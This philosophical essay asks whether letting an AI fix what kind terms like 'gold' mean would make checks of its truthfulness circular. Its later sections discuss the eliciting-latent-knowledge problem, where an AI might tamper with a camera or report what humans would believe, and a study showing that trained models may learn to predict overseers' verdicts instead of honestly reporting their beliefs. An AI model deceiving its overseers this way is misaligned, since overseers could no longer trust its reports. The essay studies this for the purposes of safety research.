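Townspeople might learn that their treasure contains two metals and go on calling both gold. Even then, the word may not have covered both all along. Perhaps their past usage didn't determine whether "gold" covered the second metal, and they settled the matter only when they learned the facts. In that case, they could have decided that the second metal wasn't gold without making a mistake.

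The three positions on AI first disagree on this question. If the extension of "gold" was fixed all along, an AI that knows more about metals can correct us, and we only have to treat its judgments as evidence. If past usage left several extensions open, evidence about metals can't show which one is right. Someone has to choose, and a community that lets an AI fix the meaning of "gold" gives that choice to the AI.

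### Decisions that look like discoveries

Most philosophers who follow Putnam and Kripke think that scientists discover what natural kind terms refer to. On their view, biologists discovered that people who called whales fish were wrong. LaPorte (2004), in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, argues that biologists and chemists have generally changed the meanings of such words instead. He thinks scientists made "Whales are mammals, not fish" true by refining the words.

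LaPorte accepts that people usually introduce kind terms by pointing to samples. When biologists name a species, they deposit a type specimen, and the name refers to whatever species that organism belongs to. Henry Fairfield Osborn named *Tyrannosaurus rex* this way in 1905. LaPorte thinks Osborn answered the qua problem by specifying that he was naming a species, since the fossil belonged to only one. Later researchers can then find out whether another skeleton belongs to *T. rex* without having to decide anything about the name.

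LaPorte disagrees with the tradition about what happens when research shows that the samples belong to several kinds, each of which fits the earlier use of the word. The platypus, for example, has fur and feeds its young on milk, but it lays eggs. Neil Levy (2004), reviewing the book in *Metapsychology*, explains that for LaPorte such animals exposed a vagueness in "mammal" that nobody had suspected. Zoologists could have excluded egg-layers just as correctly as they included them. They could even have concluded that "mammal" named no natural kind, as they did with "algae".

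Levy says biologists could have decided whether or not to classify whales as fish, but they could not have classified them as rodents. The facts about whales' ancestry and anatomy limit the options, and scientists discover those facts.

LaPorte applies the same reasoning to Twin Earth. He thinks that people who learned about XYZ could have called it "water" or kept the word for H2O, and that either choice would have been equally correct. On his account, "XYZ is water" was neither clearly true nor clearly false in 1750. A later decision would make it clearly one or the other, and he counts that gain in precision as scientific progress.

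The meaning of "species" changed in this way after Darwin. Earlier naturalists held that a species must include all the relatives of its members. If all living things are related, that condition leaves only one species. John Dupré points out in his review of LaPorte for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that biologists could have accepted this result and denied that any species had ever evolved into another, but they dropped the condition instead. Dupré finds LaPorte's account of such cases persuasive, though he doubts that people generally try to make vague words precise, or that they would gain much if they did. For example, he sees no benefit in persuading anyone that birds are dinosaurs.

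Robert Wilson (2004), in *Philosophy in Review*, asks why LaPorte treats a change of meaning as ruling out a discovery. He has a point, since the same episode can include both. Biologists discovered that whales descend from land mammals, and this would be a discovery however anyone used "fish". LaPorte can accept this, because he denies only that they also discovered which animals "fish" had always applied to. But it means that a word's history is rarely all discovery or all decision, so each disputed sentence needs a separate answer.

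### Jade

Jade is the closest historical case to Twin Earth. The word covers two materials that look and feel alike when carved. Nephrite is a silicate of calcium, magnesium and iron, while jadeite is a silicate of sodium and aluminium. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, Putnam mentioned "jade" as a word whose samples turned out to have two different structures. In his account, Chinese speakers had always applied their word to both materials, so samples of both gave the word its reference. "Water" was different because people on Earth had only ever sampled H2O.

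LaPorte disputes the history. According to Levy's summary, Chinese craftsmen had worked only nephrite for thousands of years before they encountered jadeite. They knew nephrite so well that they immediately recognised the new stone as a different mineral. If Putnam's account of "water" applied to the Chinese word for jade, they should have refused to use that word for jadeite. Instead, after a period of debate and uncertainty, they extended the word to it. *Contra to Putnam's Twin Earth* (2009), a blog post that retells LaPorte's account, adds that they called the two stones "new jade" and "old jade".

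The French chemist Alexis Damour analysed nephrite in 1846. Many Chinese carvings reached Europe after British and French troops looted the Summer Palace in Beijing in 1860. *Chinese Jade*, an article on the Guangzhou jade market, reports that Damour found that the intensely green ones differed chemically from nephrite. He published the original description of jadeite in *Notice et analyse sur le jade vert* in 1863. By then, Chinese carvers had been telling jadeite from nephrite for decades without knowing what either was made of.

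If LaPorte is right about the history, the Chinese carvers decided to count the new stone as jade because it suited the purposes for which people valued the old one. Earlier speakers had not been wrong, since they had called only nephrite "jade" and nephrite is still jade.

Levy doubts that the example shows as much as LaPorte wants it to. Chinese speakers continued to distinguish the stones, at least sometimes, and Levy compares their use of one name for both to our calling koalas "bears" without classifying them with grizzlies.

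Archaeology raises a more basic problem, because the Chinese word *yu* may not have named a natural kind. Barnes (2018) explains that it traditionally meant beautiful stones worthy of being made into ritual objects and ornaments. Nephrite was available in China, and jadeite arrived from Burma after 1784, which supports LaPorte's order of events against Putnam's. But Barnes adds that many other rocks and minerals have also been called *yu*. If the word meant something like "precious stone", carvers didn't have to decide whether jadeite counted, because it was beautiful and worth carving. We could then learn little from *yu* about kind terms like "water".

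The European word "jade" comes from a Spanish name for stones from the Americas that people wore to cure pains in the side, and Central American jade is jadeite. European speakers may therefore have applied the word to both materials long before Damour distinguished them, which is roughly what Putnam said about the Chinese. Even so, Europeans could have kept "jade" for only one of the two after Damour's analysis, but they went on using it for both.

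Other gemstones support LaPorte's general claim better than jade does. Levy reports that LaPorte compares topaz with ruby. People first used "topaz" only for a yellow stone, then extended it to blue stones with basically the same structure. They kept "ruby" for red stones, although stones of other colours have the same structure as rubies. Iron pyrite, or fool's gold, shows the remaining possible outcome, since it looks like gold but has a different composition, and people don't count it as gold.

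| Word | Earlier samples | Other material | Same structure? | Does the word cover it now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz | Yellow stones | Blue stones | Yes | Yes |
| Ruby | Red stones | Stones of other colours | Yes | No |
| Jade | Nephrite | Jadeite | No | Yes |
| Gold | Gold | Iron pyrite | No | No |

So hidden structure does not always determine how people extend a word. A defender of Putnam can reply that "ruby" and "jade" are jewellers' words, and that jewellers care about colour and feel. Putnam himself may have agreed. In *Putnam's Theory of Natural Kinds and Their Names Is Not the Same as Kripke's*, Hacking (2007) points out that Putnam counted two liquids as the same if they agreed in important physical properties, and held that importance depends on people's interests. For Putnam, hidden structure was only what normally mattered. *Externalism without Essentialism* also distinguishes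 Putnam's view from Kripke's, and rejects Kripke's belief in essences as untenable given how scientists classify things.

If interests help determine what counts as the same stuff, then to apply "gold" correctly to new cases, an AI has to know what people want the word for as well as facts about metals. Otherwise, it has to substitute interests of its own.

### One element or several

"Gold" names a chemical element, and we would expect elements to be easier to classify than gemstones. *On Chemical Natural Kinds* (2020) criticises LaPorte's treatment of jade and ruby. It also distinguishes the abstract notion of an element from the simple substance a chemist can hold.

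In the early twentieth century, chemists had to reconsider what an element was. They had assumed that each element had its own atomic weight as well as its own chemical behaviour. In 1914, Theodore Richards and Max Lembert reported that lead from radioactive minerals had a lower atomic weight than ordinary lead but behaved the same chemically. The difference came from isotopes, atoms with the same number of protons but different numbers of neutrons. Kasimir Fajans thought that isotopes should count as different elements. Friedrich Paneth wanted to count all the isotopes of lead as one element because they shared the same chemical behaviour, and chemists adopted his classification.

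Both proposals fit everything chemists had measured. Paneth's was more convenient because it kept the periodic table intact, but someone who followed Fajans would not have been wrong about any sample of lead. So even the chemists' idea of an element depended partly on a choice.

The choice was narrow, though. Lead would not have counted as gold under either proposal, and plumbers would still have called their pipes lead. An AI facing a similar question about gold would be choosing between a few good candidates, and its choice might affect only samples that most people would never handle.

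### Whale oil in a New York court

In 1818, a New York jury had to decide whether whale oil was fish oil. *Maurice v. Judd, 1818*, by the Historical Society of the New York Courts, explains that the state had passed a law to protect buyers from contaminated oil. The law required all fish oil on sale to be gauged, inspected and branded, with a $25 penalty for each barrel that was not. Samuel Judd bought three barrels of uninspected whale oil, and James Maurice, an inspector, sued him for the penalty. Judd replied that whale oil was not fish oil, so the law did not apply.

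Judd's main expert was Samuel Mitchill, a professor of natural history and a former US senator. He testified that "a whale is no more a fish than a man" and that only politicians and lawyers still claimed otherwise. Maurice's lawyers presented evidence that people commonly understood "fish oil" to include whale oil, and cited scripture. After 15 minutes, the jury found for Maurice.

Judd asked for a new trial. The judge, Richard Riker, knew that the legislature was considering another fish oil bill, and he waited for the result. The new law limited inspection to oil from fish livers. Riker reasoned that the legislators would not have needed to narrow the law unless the old one had covered whale oil, so he refused Judd's request.

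The jury decided this case on common usage and the purpose of a law. Its verdict did not imply that earlier speakers had been wrong to call whales fish, or that Mitchill was wrong about whales. The verdict doesn't reveal whether the jurors agreed with him about the animal. They may have agreed and still found for Maurice, because traders could use "fish oil" for oil from whatever whalers and fishermen caught, without implying that everything they caught was a fish.

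Mitchill's side lost the trial, but most English speakers now agree that whales are not fish. On the traditional view, people at the time who called whales fish were mistaken, and biologists gradually corrected them. On LaPorte's view, "fish" was too vague to either include or exclude whales until biologists persuaded the public to use the word more narrowly. The trial gives LaPorte some support, because people who had heard an expert explain the zoology could still disagree about the word without disputing anything he had told them about whales.

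### The vote on Pluto

The International Astronomical Union (IAU, 2006) decided Pluto's status at its August 2006 meeting in Prague, where any member present could vote by raising a yellow ballot. Its new definition required a planet to orbit the Sun, be nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto failed the last condition because it shares its region with many other icy bodies, so it became a "dwarf planet".

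The decision could easily have been different. *Pluto Demoted* describes how a first committee failed for a year to agree on a definition, and how astronomers rewrote a second committee's proposal and debated the question right up to the vote. Schilling's *Planets and Dwarf Planets* reports that the original draft, published on 16 August, would have counted Pluto as a planet, along with the asteroid Ceres and a recently discovered object then called 2003 UB313. The final vote was on 24 August, and astronomers learned nothing about Pluto in those eight days that could explain the change.

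Much depended on wording. Another resolution would have called the remaining eight "classical planets", leaving room for dwarf planets to be another kind of planet. According to the IAU, it received 91 votes in favor, and nobody counted the votes against because they were clearly the majority. The resolution on Pluto itself passed by 237 votes to 157, with 17 abstentions.

The voters had scientific reasons. By 2006, astronomers knew of many bodies in Pluto's part of the solar system, and at least one seemed comparable in size. If Pluto was a planet, consistency might have required adding others. Astronomers had stopped counting Ceres as a planet in the nineteenth century for a similar reason, without a vote, after they found more and more objects in similar orbits.

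People who called Pluto a planet in 1950 were wrong about some things, since they did not know what surrounded it. But they do not seem to have been wrong to use the word "planet", because the same facts were compatible with a definition that included Pluto. Mike Brown, whose team had found 2003 UB313, joked on the day of the vote, "As of today I have no longer discovered a planet". The vote changed only what to call the object he had discovered.

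"Planet" is a doubtful example of a kind term. The ancient Greeks used their version of the word for the Sun and Moon too, and astronomers may have combined several natural groupings under one name. Pluto's reclassification is therefore weak evidence about how words like "gold" work. It is better evidence of scientists' authority over words, because schools and textbooks followed the IAU, and a child who learns the eight planets today may well think astronomers discovered that Pluto is not one of them.

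Holding a vote on a question does not by itself show that the answer is a matter of choice. Palaeontologists could vote on whether a skeleton belonged to *T. rex*, and the majority could be wrong. But the astronomers who lost the vote on Pluto were not wrong about it, and nobody expects better telescopes to show which side was right.

### Taxonomies that a computer produces

Biologists already use computers to redraw biological categories. Bacteria have few visible features, so biologists traditionally classified them by shape and by what they could digest. In 2018, Donovan Parks, Philip Hugenholtz and colleagues in Australia published the Genome Taxonomy Database, which classifies bacteria by ancestry. Their program compared 120 proteins that almost all bacteria have and built a family tree from the differences. The researchers then broke up groups whose members had no common ancestor exclusive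 to the group, and tried to make ranks such as genus and family mean the same thing throughout the tree.

A bare family tree does not say which branches are genera and which are families. The researchers gave every branching point a score called relative evolutionary divergence, which runs from 0 at the root of the tree to 1 at the organisms alive today. The score of a branching point is

p + (d / u) × (1 − p)

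where p is the score of the previous branching point, d is the distance from that point to the new one, and u is the average distance from the previous point to all the living descendants of the new one. Suppose that the previous point scores 0.4, the new one lies 0.2 units beyond it, and the living descendants lie 0.6 units beyond it on average. The new point has covered a third of the distance to the present, so it scores 0.4 plus a third of 0.6, which is 0.6.

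Groups of the same rank should have similar scores. If a supposed family scored more than about 0.1 above or below the typical family, the researchers considered changing its rank. The new system reclassified 58 per cent of the 94,759 genomes in the database. The researchers divided the genus *Clostridium*, which includes the bacteria that cause tetanus and botulism, into 121 genera in 29 families because its members were so distantly related.

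Some of this was discovery. The family tree showed that the members of *Clostridium* are not all one another's closest relatives, so a biologist who believed they were was wrong. Other parts were choices, such as making ranks follow evolutionary divergence and setting the tolerance at 0.1. A tolerance of 0.05 would have moved more groups without contradicting anything about the bacteria. Earlier biologists who drew a family's boundaries more widely were therefore not wrong in the way they were about ancestry.

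Researchers decide which proteins to compare, what the ranks should measure and which groups keep the old names, while the program calculates distances and scores. The program doesn't use the word "*Clostridium*" itself, so it has no usage for anyone to defer to. Other biologists can choose whether to use the result. For example, the family tree places *Shigella*, which causes dysentery, inside the species *Escherichia coli*. The database's curators have reclassified it to match, but hospital laboratories still report *Shigella* under its own name because doctors need to know when a patient has it.

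A learned model comes closer to producing its own categories, because nobody writes down its sorting rule. In *Using artificial intelligence to document the hidden RNA virosphere* (2024), Xin Hou, Mang Shi and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise the protein that RNA viruses use to copy themselves. It helped them identify more than 160,000 potential virus species. But people had chosen the protein for the network to look for, and the researchers sorted the species into 180 large groups by comparing sequences.

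AI contributed slightly more to the discovery of the enzyme system that Anthropic announced in September 2026, since according to the company an AI agent noticed the pattern itself. But the category was new and did not displace any existing word. Neither case is a precedent for an AI model changing what an existing kind term covers and persuading people to adopt the change.

### Telling discovery from choice

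These cases suggest a way to tell whether a finding reveals what a word already covered. We can ask how people who used the word competently before the finding would have applied it if they had been told the facts, but not what scientists later decided to say. If they would have accepted only one way of applying the word, the finding revealed what the word already covered. If they would have accepted more than one, past usage had left the matter open and someone later made a choice.

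The facts have to be described in words that don't prejudge the answer. Telling a jeweller that scientists have found "a new form of gold" already classifies the metal as gold, while describing its structure and behaviour does not. It also helps to ask whether someone who gave the opposite answer would be making a mistake. An astronomer might prefer to count eight planets and still regard a colleague's longer list as reasonable.

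A shipment of Arctic rock is a clear case of discovery. In 1578, Martin Frobisher's fleet brought more than a thousand tons of ore to England from what is now Baffin Island, after some assayers had reported gold in earlier samples. Attempts to refine it produced almost nothing of value. If someone had told Frobisher's investors in advance what the rock contained, none of them would have accepted "it's gold" as a reasonable way to use the word, so they and the assayers who reported gold were wrong.

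The vote on Pluto counts as a choice, because the draft and final resolutions are good evidence that informed astronomers could have accepted either list of planets. The Chinese carvers are a harder case. Those who debated what to call jadeite may have been willing to accept either answer, but if *yu* meant any beautiful stone worth carving, jadeite was already *yu*. For *Clostridium*, the answer depends on the sentence, since biologists discovered which bacteria are related but chose how many families to sort them into.

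The test shows where Putnam and LaPorte disagree about "water" in 1750, but it doesn't settle who is right. Putnam expects Oscar to say that XYZ is not water once he knows the chemistry. LaPorte thinks Oscar could reasonably say that it is or that it isn't. Tobia and colleagues collected answers that something can be water in one sense but not in another, which gives LaPorte some support.

The test borrows its method from Jackson and Chalmers, so a pure externalist may object that it measures people's opinions about a word and not what the word refers to. If Lewis is right that reference favours natural groupings whatever people intend, people might accept either outcome when only one is correct, and the test would count some discoveries as choices. But the externalist then needs some other reason to think that the word already had a definite extension. An AI's ability to draw a sharp boundary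 is not enough, because Damour could draw one between nephrite and jadeite, and "jade" still covers both.

People may also accept an outcome only because an expert or a machine has recommended it. Braisby's students often changed their answers when they learned what biologists thought. To use the test with an AI, an examiner would therefore give the chemists the AI's measurements and ask for their verdicts before revealing its label.

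Suppose the AI shows that, of the 20 disputed metal samples, the 5 that only the chemists called gold are a cheaper metal under a thick layer of gold. Any chemist would withdraw the label on learning this, so the chemists were wrong and the AI has corrected them. Suppose also that the other 15, which only the AI called gold, have an unusual structure, and that chemists who hear it described would accept either answer about whether they are gold. Then nobody has yet made a mistake about those 15. The AI knows more about them than the chemists do, but that does not make "this is gold" true of them.

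If the AI only supplies evidence, the chemists can accept everything it reports about the structure and still have to decide what to call the 15 samples. If they let the AI fix the meaning of "gold", all 15 count as gold because the AI called them gold. The chemists could easily mistake this for another correction, since the AI had just been right about the other 5.

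## Why deference to the AI makes a truthfulness check circular

Suppose the chemists let the AI fix the meaning of "gold" and later want to know how often it tells the truth about metals. To mark its answers about the 100 samples, they need an extension of "gold" by which to judge each answer right or wrong. Each of the three positions gives them a different extension.

### The same answers under different standards

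If the chemists' own verdicts are the standard, each of the 20 disagreements counts as an error by the AI. This makes the marking easy, but the chemists can't learn about their own mistakes from it. Even the 5 gold-plated samples count against the AI, although it was right about what they were made of.

If the metal itself is the standard, nobody knows the number of errors until someone tests the disputed samples. Suppose that "gold" already has a definite extension, and that tests show the 5 plated samples are not gold and 12 of the 15 samples that only the AI called gold are gold. The AI then has 3 errors and the chemists have 17. These add up to 20 because exactly one side is wrong about each disputed sample. Any mistakes they share about the other 80 samples would raise both figures.

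If the AI's usage is the standard, the AI gets a perfect score whether or not it lies. For example, it might examine ten of the samples that it and the chemists both called gold, classify them as gold, but report that they aren't. The table shows how many of its 100 answers count as errors, assuming those ten samples really are gold.

| Standard | Errors if the AI is honest | Errors if it lies about ten samples |
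|---|---|---|
| The chemists' verdicts | 20 | 30 |
| The metal itself | 3 | 13 |
| The AI's own classification | 0 | 10 |
| The AI's reports | 0 | 0 |

The chemists can learn nothing about the AI's honesty from a perfect score in the last row. If they thought beforehand that there was a 30 per cent chance it had lied, they should still think so afterwards, because an honest AI and a lying one were both certain to score 100, as was a machine that labelled the samples by tossing a coin.

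Defenders of the first position make several assumptions, and most of them are not to blame for this result. They assume that the AI knows more about gold than any chemist, but a knowledgeable AI can still lie or misread an instrument. They may also assume that people and the AI mean the same thing by "gold". That leaves room for error too, since two people who mean the same thing by "elm" can both mistake a beech for an elm. The perfect score comes from the second premise of this argument:

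1. "This is gold" is true of a sample if and only if the sample belongs to the extension of "gold".
2. The extension of "gold" consists of the samples that the AI calls gold.
3. Therefore, "this is gold" is true of a sample if and only if the AI calls it gold.

All three positions can accept the first premise. The second premise is the stronger form of semantic deference, in which the gardener wants "elm" to cover whatever botanists apply it to. The conclusion does not follow from the milder form, in which she wants "elm" to refer to whatever botanists refer to by it.

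A defender could weaken the second premise by saying that "gold" covers whatever the AI would call gold after careful examination. The AI could then make a hasty mistake, and an examiner might catch it by asking again. But an AI that gave the same false answer every time would still be right by definition.

People have sometimes accepted a standard that could not be wrong. From 1889 to 2019, a metal cylinder kept near Paris had a mass of exactly one kilogram by definition. Metrologists found that the masses of the cylinder and its official copies had drifted apart by around 50 micrograms over a century, but no measurement could have shown that the cylinder's mass was no longer one kilogram. This did little harm, because metrologists could compare the cylinder with its copies, and it couldn't change its mass to mislead anyone. People also didn't rely on the cylinder to learn facts about nature,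 as they would rely on the AI.

### What the AI believes and what it reports

Nobody who recommends deferring to an AI wants to defer to its lies, so a defender could say that "gold" covers the samples that the AI sincerely classifies as gold. Under this standard, the third in the table, the ten lies are errors.

Deferring to the AI's sincere use of "gold" removes the distinction between honesty and truthfulness, because an honest AI could never be wrong about what is gold. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines a truthful answer as one that matches the facts and an honest answer as the one the speaker considers most likely. It describes a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time. When the linesmen wrongly report that a player is offside and the referee repeats it, the referee is honest but not truthful.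 That could never happen if "offside" meant whatever the referee sincerely judged to be offside.

There is also the practical problem that the examiner sees only reports. An honest AI that classifies 70 samples as gold would report 70. An AI that classifies 80 as gold and lies about ten would also report 70, and the two could give the same answer about every sample. The first has made no errors and the second ten, but nobody could tell from the reports alone which AI they were dealing with.

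To read the AI's classification from its internal workings, researchers would first have to establish which internal state represents gold rather than something else, such as a high market price. They usually do that by showing the system samples whose labels they already trust. If those labels came from the AI's reports, the researchers would only have found a state that correlates with the AI's saying "gold".

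### When each side defers to the other

So far the chemists have deferred to the AI, and the AI's own usage has depended on nothing else. A language model, however, learns the word "gold" from people. If its word refers to whatever people apply theirs to, and people let theirs refer to whatever the model applies its word to, each extension depends on the other. Write E(human) for the extension of "gold" as people use it and E(AI) for its extension as the AI uses it. Mutual deference then requires

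E(human) = E(AI)

E(AI) = E(human)

These two conditions amount to one, and any way of sorting the samples into gold and not gold satisfies it as long as both sides adopt the same sorting. Three samples can be sorted in 8 ways, from calling none of them gold to calling all of them gold. Because each sample can be called gold or not, n samples can be sorted in 2^n ways, which is about 1.3 × 10^30 for 100 samples.

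An anchor sample is one whose classification was settled before the AI classified it and independently of the AI. If both sides keep k of the n samples fixed as anchors, only 2^(n−k) ways of sorting remain. Even if all 80 samples on which the chemists and the AI agree were anchors, they could still sort the other 20 in 1,048,576 ways without breaking either condition.

This calculation is only an illustration. It treats each sample as a separate decision, though nobody would call one half of a bar gold and the other half lead, and it ignores everything that would make some sortings more likely than others. If "gold" applies to whatever is the same metal as the anchor samples, as Putnam thought, a few anchors can settle whether each sample is gold. But then the metal's nature mostly determines the answer, and neither side is simply deferring to the other. Kripke's objection to circular theories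 of names rests on the same point.

In section 258 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines keeping a diary of a private sensation and writing "S" on the days when it occurs. He has no way of checking whether today's sensation is the one he first called "S". He writes that one would like to say "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", and concludes that here we can't talk about being right at all. The chemists who take the AI's reports as their standard are in a similar position, because by "right" they can only mean "what the AI said".

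Adding a second party doesn't help if that party only follows the first. A few sections later, Wittgenstein compares this to buying several copies of the morning paper to check that what it says is true. Chemists who updated their records to match the AI, and then checked the AI against those records, would be doing much the same. But anyone can weigh the chemists' metal samples, whereas nobody else can examine the diarist's sensation. The chemists' check is circular because of a policy they adopted, and they can fix it by giving up that policy.

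### A diamond in a vault

AI safety researchers study a related problem, though nobody there has proposed letting an AI determine what words mean. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train an AI to report what it knows but people can't observe. Their main example is an AI that protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. "Diamond" is itself a kind term, since it refers to a crystal form of carbon and not to glass, which can look very similar.

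For each sequence of actions the AI considers, a part of the system called the predictor works out what the vault's camera will show. People watch the predicted videos, and the AI carries out a plan whose video looks good to them. Many of the plans are too complicated for people to follow, so a plan that looks good may involve swapping the diamond for a fake or tampering with the camera. To predict correctly what a tampered camera will show, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues want to extract that information by asking questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?"

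They add a second part, the reporter, which answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. People can train it only on questions whose answers they know, so they use simple plans in which any tampering is obvious. They hope that the reporter will go on to give honest answers about plans that nobody understands. Two very different reporters would do equally well in training:

- The direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every position in space, for example, the direct translator searches those positions for the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault.
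- The human simulator takes the predicted video and works out what a person who watched it would believe.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened. But if a robber puts a convincing picture in front of the camera and takes the diamond, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there. If people make any mistakes in the training answers, the human simulator does better in training because it reproduces those mistakes.

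Christiano and colleagues consider a series of training methods and look for a case in which each would fail. One method penalises complicated reporters, because a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason. But a direct translator also becomes more complicated as the predictor grows and represents the world less as we do, so simulating a human could eventually be simpler. None of the methods they examine works in every case, though when they wrote the report Christiano gave perhaps a 50 per cent chance that some method could.

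The human simulator differs from the third position on AI and meaning because its standard is human belief rather than human usage. People who watch the faked video believe that the diamond is in the room. But they use "diamond" for a particular mineral, and would withdraw their answer if someone showed them the empty pedestal, so the human simulator is wrong by their own usage.

Deferring to the reporter would define the problem away instead of solving it. If "diamond" referred to whatever the reporter calls a diamond, a glass copy would be a diamond whenever the reporter called it one. The direct translator and the human simulator would then both be correct about the object in the vault, so we would have no reason to prefer one over the other.

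### The assumption of a true translation

Christiano and colleagues assume that a correct translation exists. In their simplified account, the predictor and the human each represent the world as a network of variables, and each of the human's variables corresponds to some function of the predictor's. The predictor might describe the world as atoms and empty space while people think about solid objects, but solid objects are made of atoms, so facts about atoms determine whether the diamond is in the room. The researchers worry that training won't reward a reporter for giving the translation, even if the system could find it easily.

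The assumption is reasonable for a stolen diamond, and Christiano and colleagues restrict themselves to cases like that. They count an answer as a failure of a training method only if it is unambiguously wrong about something people already understand. They also suggest that if people found the right correspondence between an AI's concepts and their own, it might "click into place". They compare this to receiving the program that runs our universe and working out which parts are the ordinary objects around us.

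But there may be no single correct translation for the 15 samples that only the AI called gold. If past usage left open whether "gold" covers metal with an unusual structure, the AI could translate its category as "gold" or as "a metal closely related to gold", and neither would be a mistake. Assuming a true translation does not settle who should choose between them.

Christiano and colleagues discuss a harder case of this kind. People once believed that bad air, which they called miasma, caused disease. Suppose such people train an AI that knows about viruses, and ask it whether there was miasma at a party where ten guests caught flu. Christiano and colleagues would like the AI to say yes, because something real produced the pattern of illness that these people explain by miasma. If a poisoner had made the guests ill, the AI should say no.

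This amounts to a debatable proposal about what "miasma" refers to. Most people today would say that miasma never existed and that those who believed in it were wrong about the cause of flu. Christiano and colleagues admit that the boundaries are fuzzy, and say that deciding what the AI ought to answer would be a problem for philosophy, not machine learning. For "gold", that problem has to be solved before the check can start.

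### Interpretations that make every answer true

Even where a true translation exists, many false ones also fit everything people have said. Putnam discovered a general version of this difficulty after writing about Twin Earth. In logic, an interpretation assigns objects to names and sets of objects to general terms, and a model of some sentences is an interpretation on which they are all true. Putnam's model-theoretic argument is that our sentences have too many models for their truth to settle what our words refer to.

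The simplest version only requires swapping objects. If "Sample 1" names a gold bar and "Sample 2" names a lead bar, then "Sample 1 is gold" and "Sample 2 is not gold" are both true. They stay true if "Sample 1" instead names the lead bar, "Sample 2" names the gold bar, and "gold" applies to lead. The same method works for any number of objects and any collection of sentences, provided that every name and general term changes to match. *The model theoretic argument* gives an interpretation on which "cat" applies to cherries.

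Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, starts from a theorem about sets. Mathematicians can prove that no list, even an infinite one, contains all the real numbers. But if the axioms they use to prove this are consistent, those axioms also have models in which everything they describe would fit on such a list. The axioms therefore don't determine which things count as sets. Putnam argues that adding the rest of science doesn't help, because several interpretations would still make our theory agree with every measurement anyone could make. He concludes that our total use of the language does not fix a single intended interpretation.

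The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* presents the argument as a dilemma for people who believe in a world independent of our thinking. They must say either that a theory could pass every possible test and still be false, or that ordinary words such as "cat" have no definite reference. Putnam took the argument to refute the kind of realism that seemed to imply that "cat" might refer to cherries. He did not accept that conclusion, and preferred to explain understanding in terms of how people verify statements.

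That conclusion doesn't establish the first position. Even if truth is a matter of what investigators could verify, and an AI is the best investigator, its verdicts on gold could still be false, because what it reports today may differ from what the best possible investigation would verify. Putnam's view gives no reason to treat a hasty or dishonest report as a verification.

Lewis, whose account of natural groupings was partly an answer to Putnam, thinks Putnam's argument refutes a certain theory of reference. A detective can introduce the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders, because the words in that description already refer to things. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) explains that the problem arises when someone tries to fix the reference of all words at once by saying that they refer to whatever makes our whole theory true. Some interpretation is almost certain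 to do that, so the theory could hardly be false. Lewis compares this to a joke about a man who answers every counterexample to his theory by saying that his critics have misinterpreted him, because he meant his words in a way that allows no counterexamples.

If an AI's reports fix the meaning of "gold", the examiner interprets the word in whatever way makes the reports true and then finds that they are true. This is a small-scale version of what Lewis's joke describes. As long as only "gold" is affected, she can still check the reports by asking about the number of protons or the melting point. If she also deferred to the AI on "proton" and "temperature", those checks would become circular too.

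Putnam's argument also shows how a reporter could go wrong even if it never misstated what the predictor represents. The reporter uses a kind of dictionary that links English words to the predictor's internal states. Training rewards the reporter for matching people's answers, so it would reward any dictionary that makes those answers true. Native speakers can correct a language learner who matches a word to the wrong thing, but the predictor can't correct the reporter's dictionary.

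Suppose the camera works properly in every training example. One of the predictor's states represents a diamond on the pedestal, and another represents a diamond on the screen. The two always occur together, so the dictionary could link "the diamond is in the room" to either. If someone later tampers with the camera so that the screen shows a diamond even when the pedestal is empty, a reporter whose dictionary links the sentence to the screen will still say that the diamond is in the room. That report is true by the reporter's own dictionary, where the sentence describes the screen.

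Training examples with a visibly broken camera would expose this particular dictionary, but not a reporter that made a new dictionary for each question by working out what a person would say and then looking for an interpretation that made it true. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Model-Theoretic Argument and the Completeness Theorem* explains, Kurt Gödel proved in 1930 that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, a basic formal language, has a model, which is an interpretation that makes all the sentences true. So if people's answers are consistent with each other, and the predictor has enough internal states to serve as objects, some dictionary will make all the answers true.

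Almost any set of answers is true under some interpretation, but people want answers that are true under the interpretation they intend. Gödel's theorem shows that unintended interpretations exist, but it doesn't show that training would find one. Most of them would be enormously complicated, and a reporter that built a new one for every question would do a lot of unnecessary computation. An interpretation that counts a picture of a diamond as a diamond is a much more realistic danger, because it is simple and fits much of ordinary experience.

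### What "correct feedback" takes for granted

Friedl and colleagues expressed the vault problem mathematically in June 2026. They use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show how facts about the world, an agent's decisions and the score it gets in training affect one another. In one example, an AI receives readings of temperature, rainfall and wind, and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects the readings, but neither the AI nor its developers observe it directly, so the developers can't make the AI's score depend directly on whether the sun was shining. They can only reward the answer they consider most likely.

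Friedl and colleagues prove that if the developers make mistakes during training that follow a learnable pattern, every AI that performs as well as possible will learn to predict the developers' verdicts instead of reporting its own beliefs. They also prove that a training method with no preference among equally capable AI systems may produce one that predicts the developers' verdicts even if the developers make mistakes only later, in circumstances that training did not cover. Such methods can't guarantee an honest AI, though the result doesn't show how often they would produce a dishonest one.

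The second result assumes that feedback is always correct, which requires questions with definite correct answers. In the mathematical model, every question names one variable, such as sunshine, and an answer is truthful if it gives that variable's actual value. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and the real environment have the same variables, and that questions refer to them unambiguously in a language the developers and the AI share. They recognise that these are large assumptions, and ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in one's own picture of the world.

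Their diagrams can also represent the circle. Let Y record whether a sample is gold, and let D be the AI's answer. Normally, the metal determines Y, and the AI gets a point if D equals Y. If people let the AI's reports fix what "gold" means, an arrow runs from D to Y, and Y takes the value of D. Every way of answering then earns the point, so training can't favor one over another.

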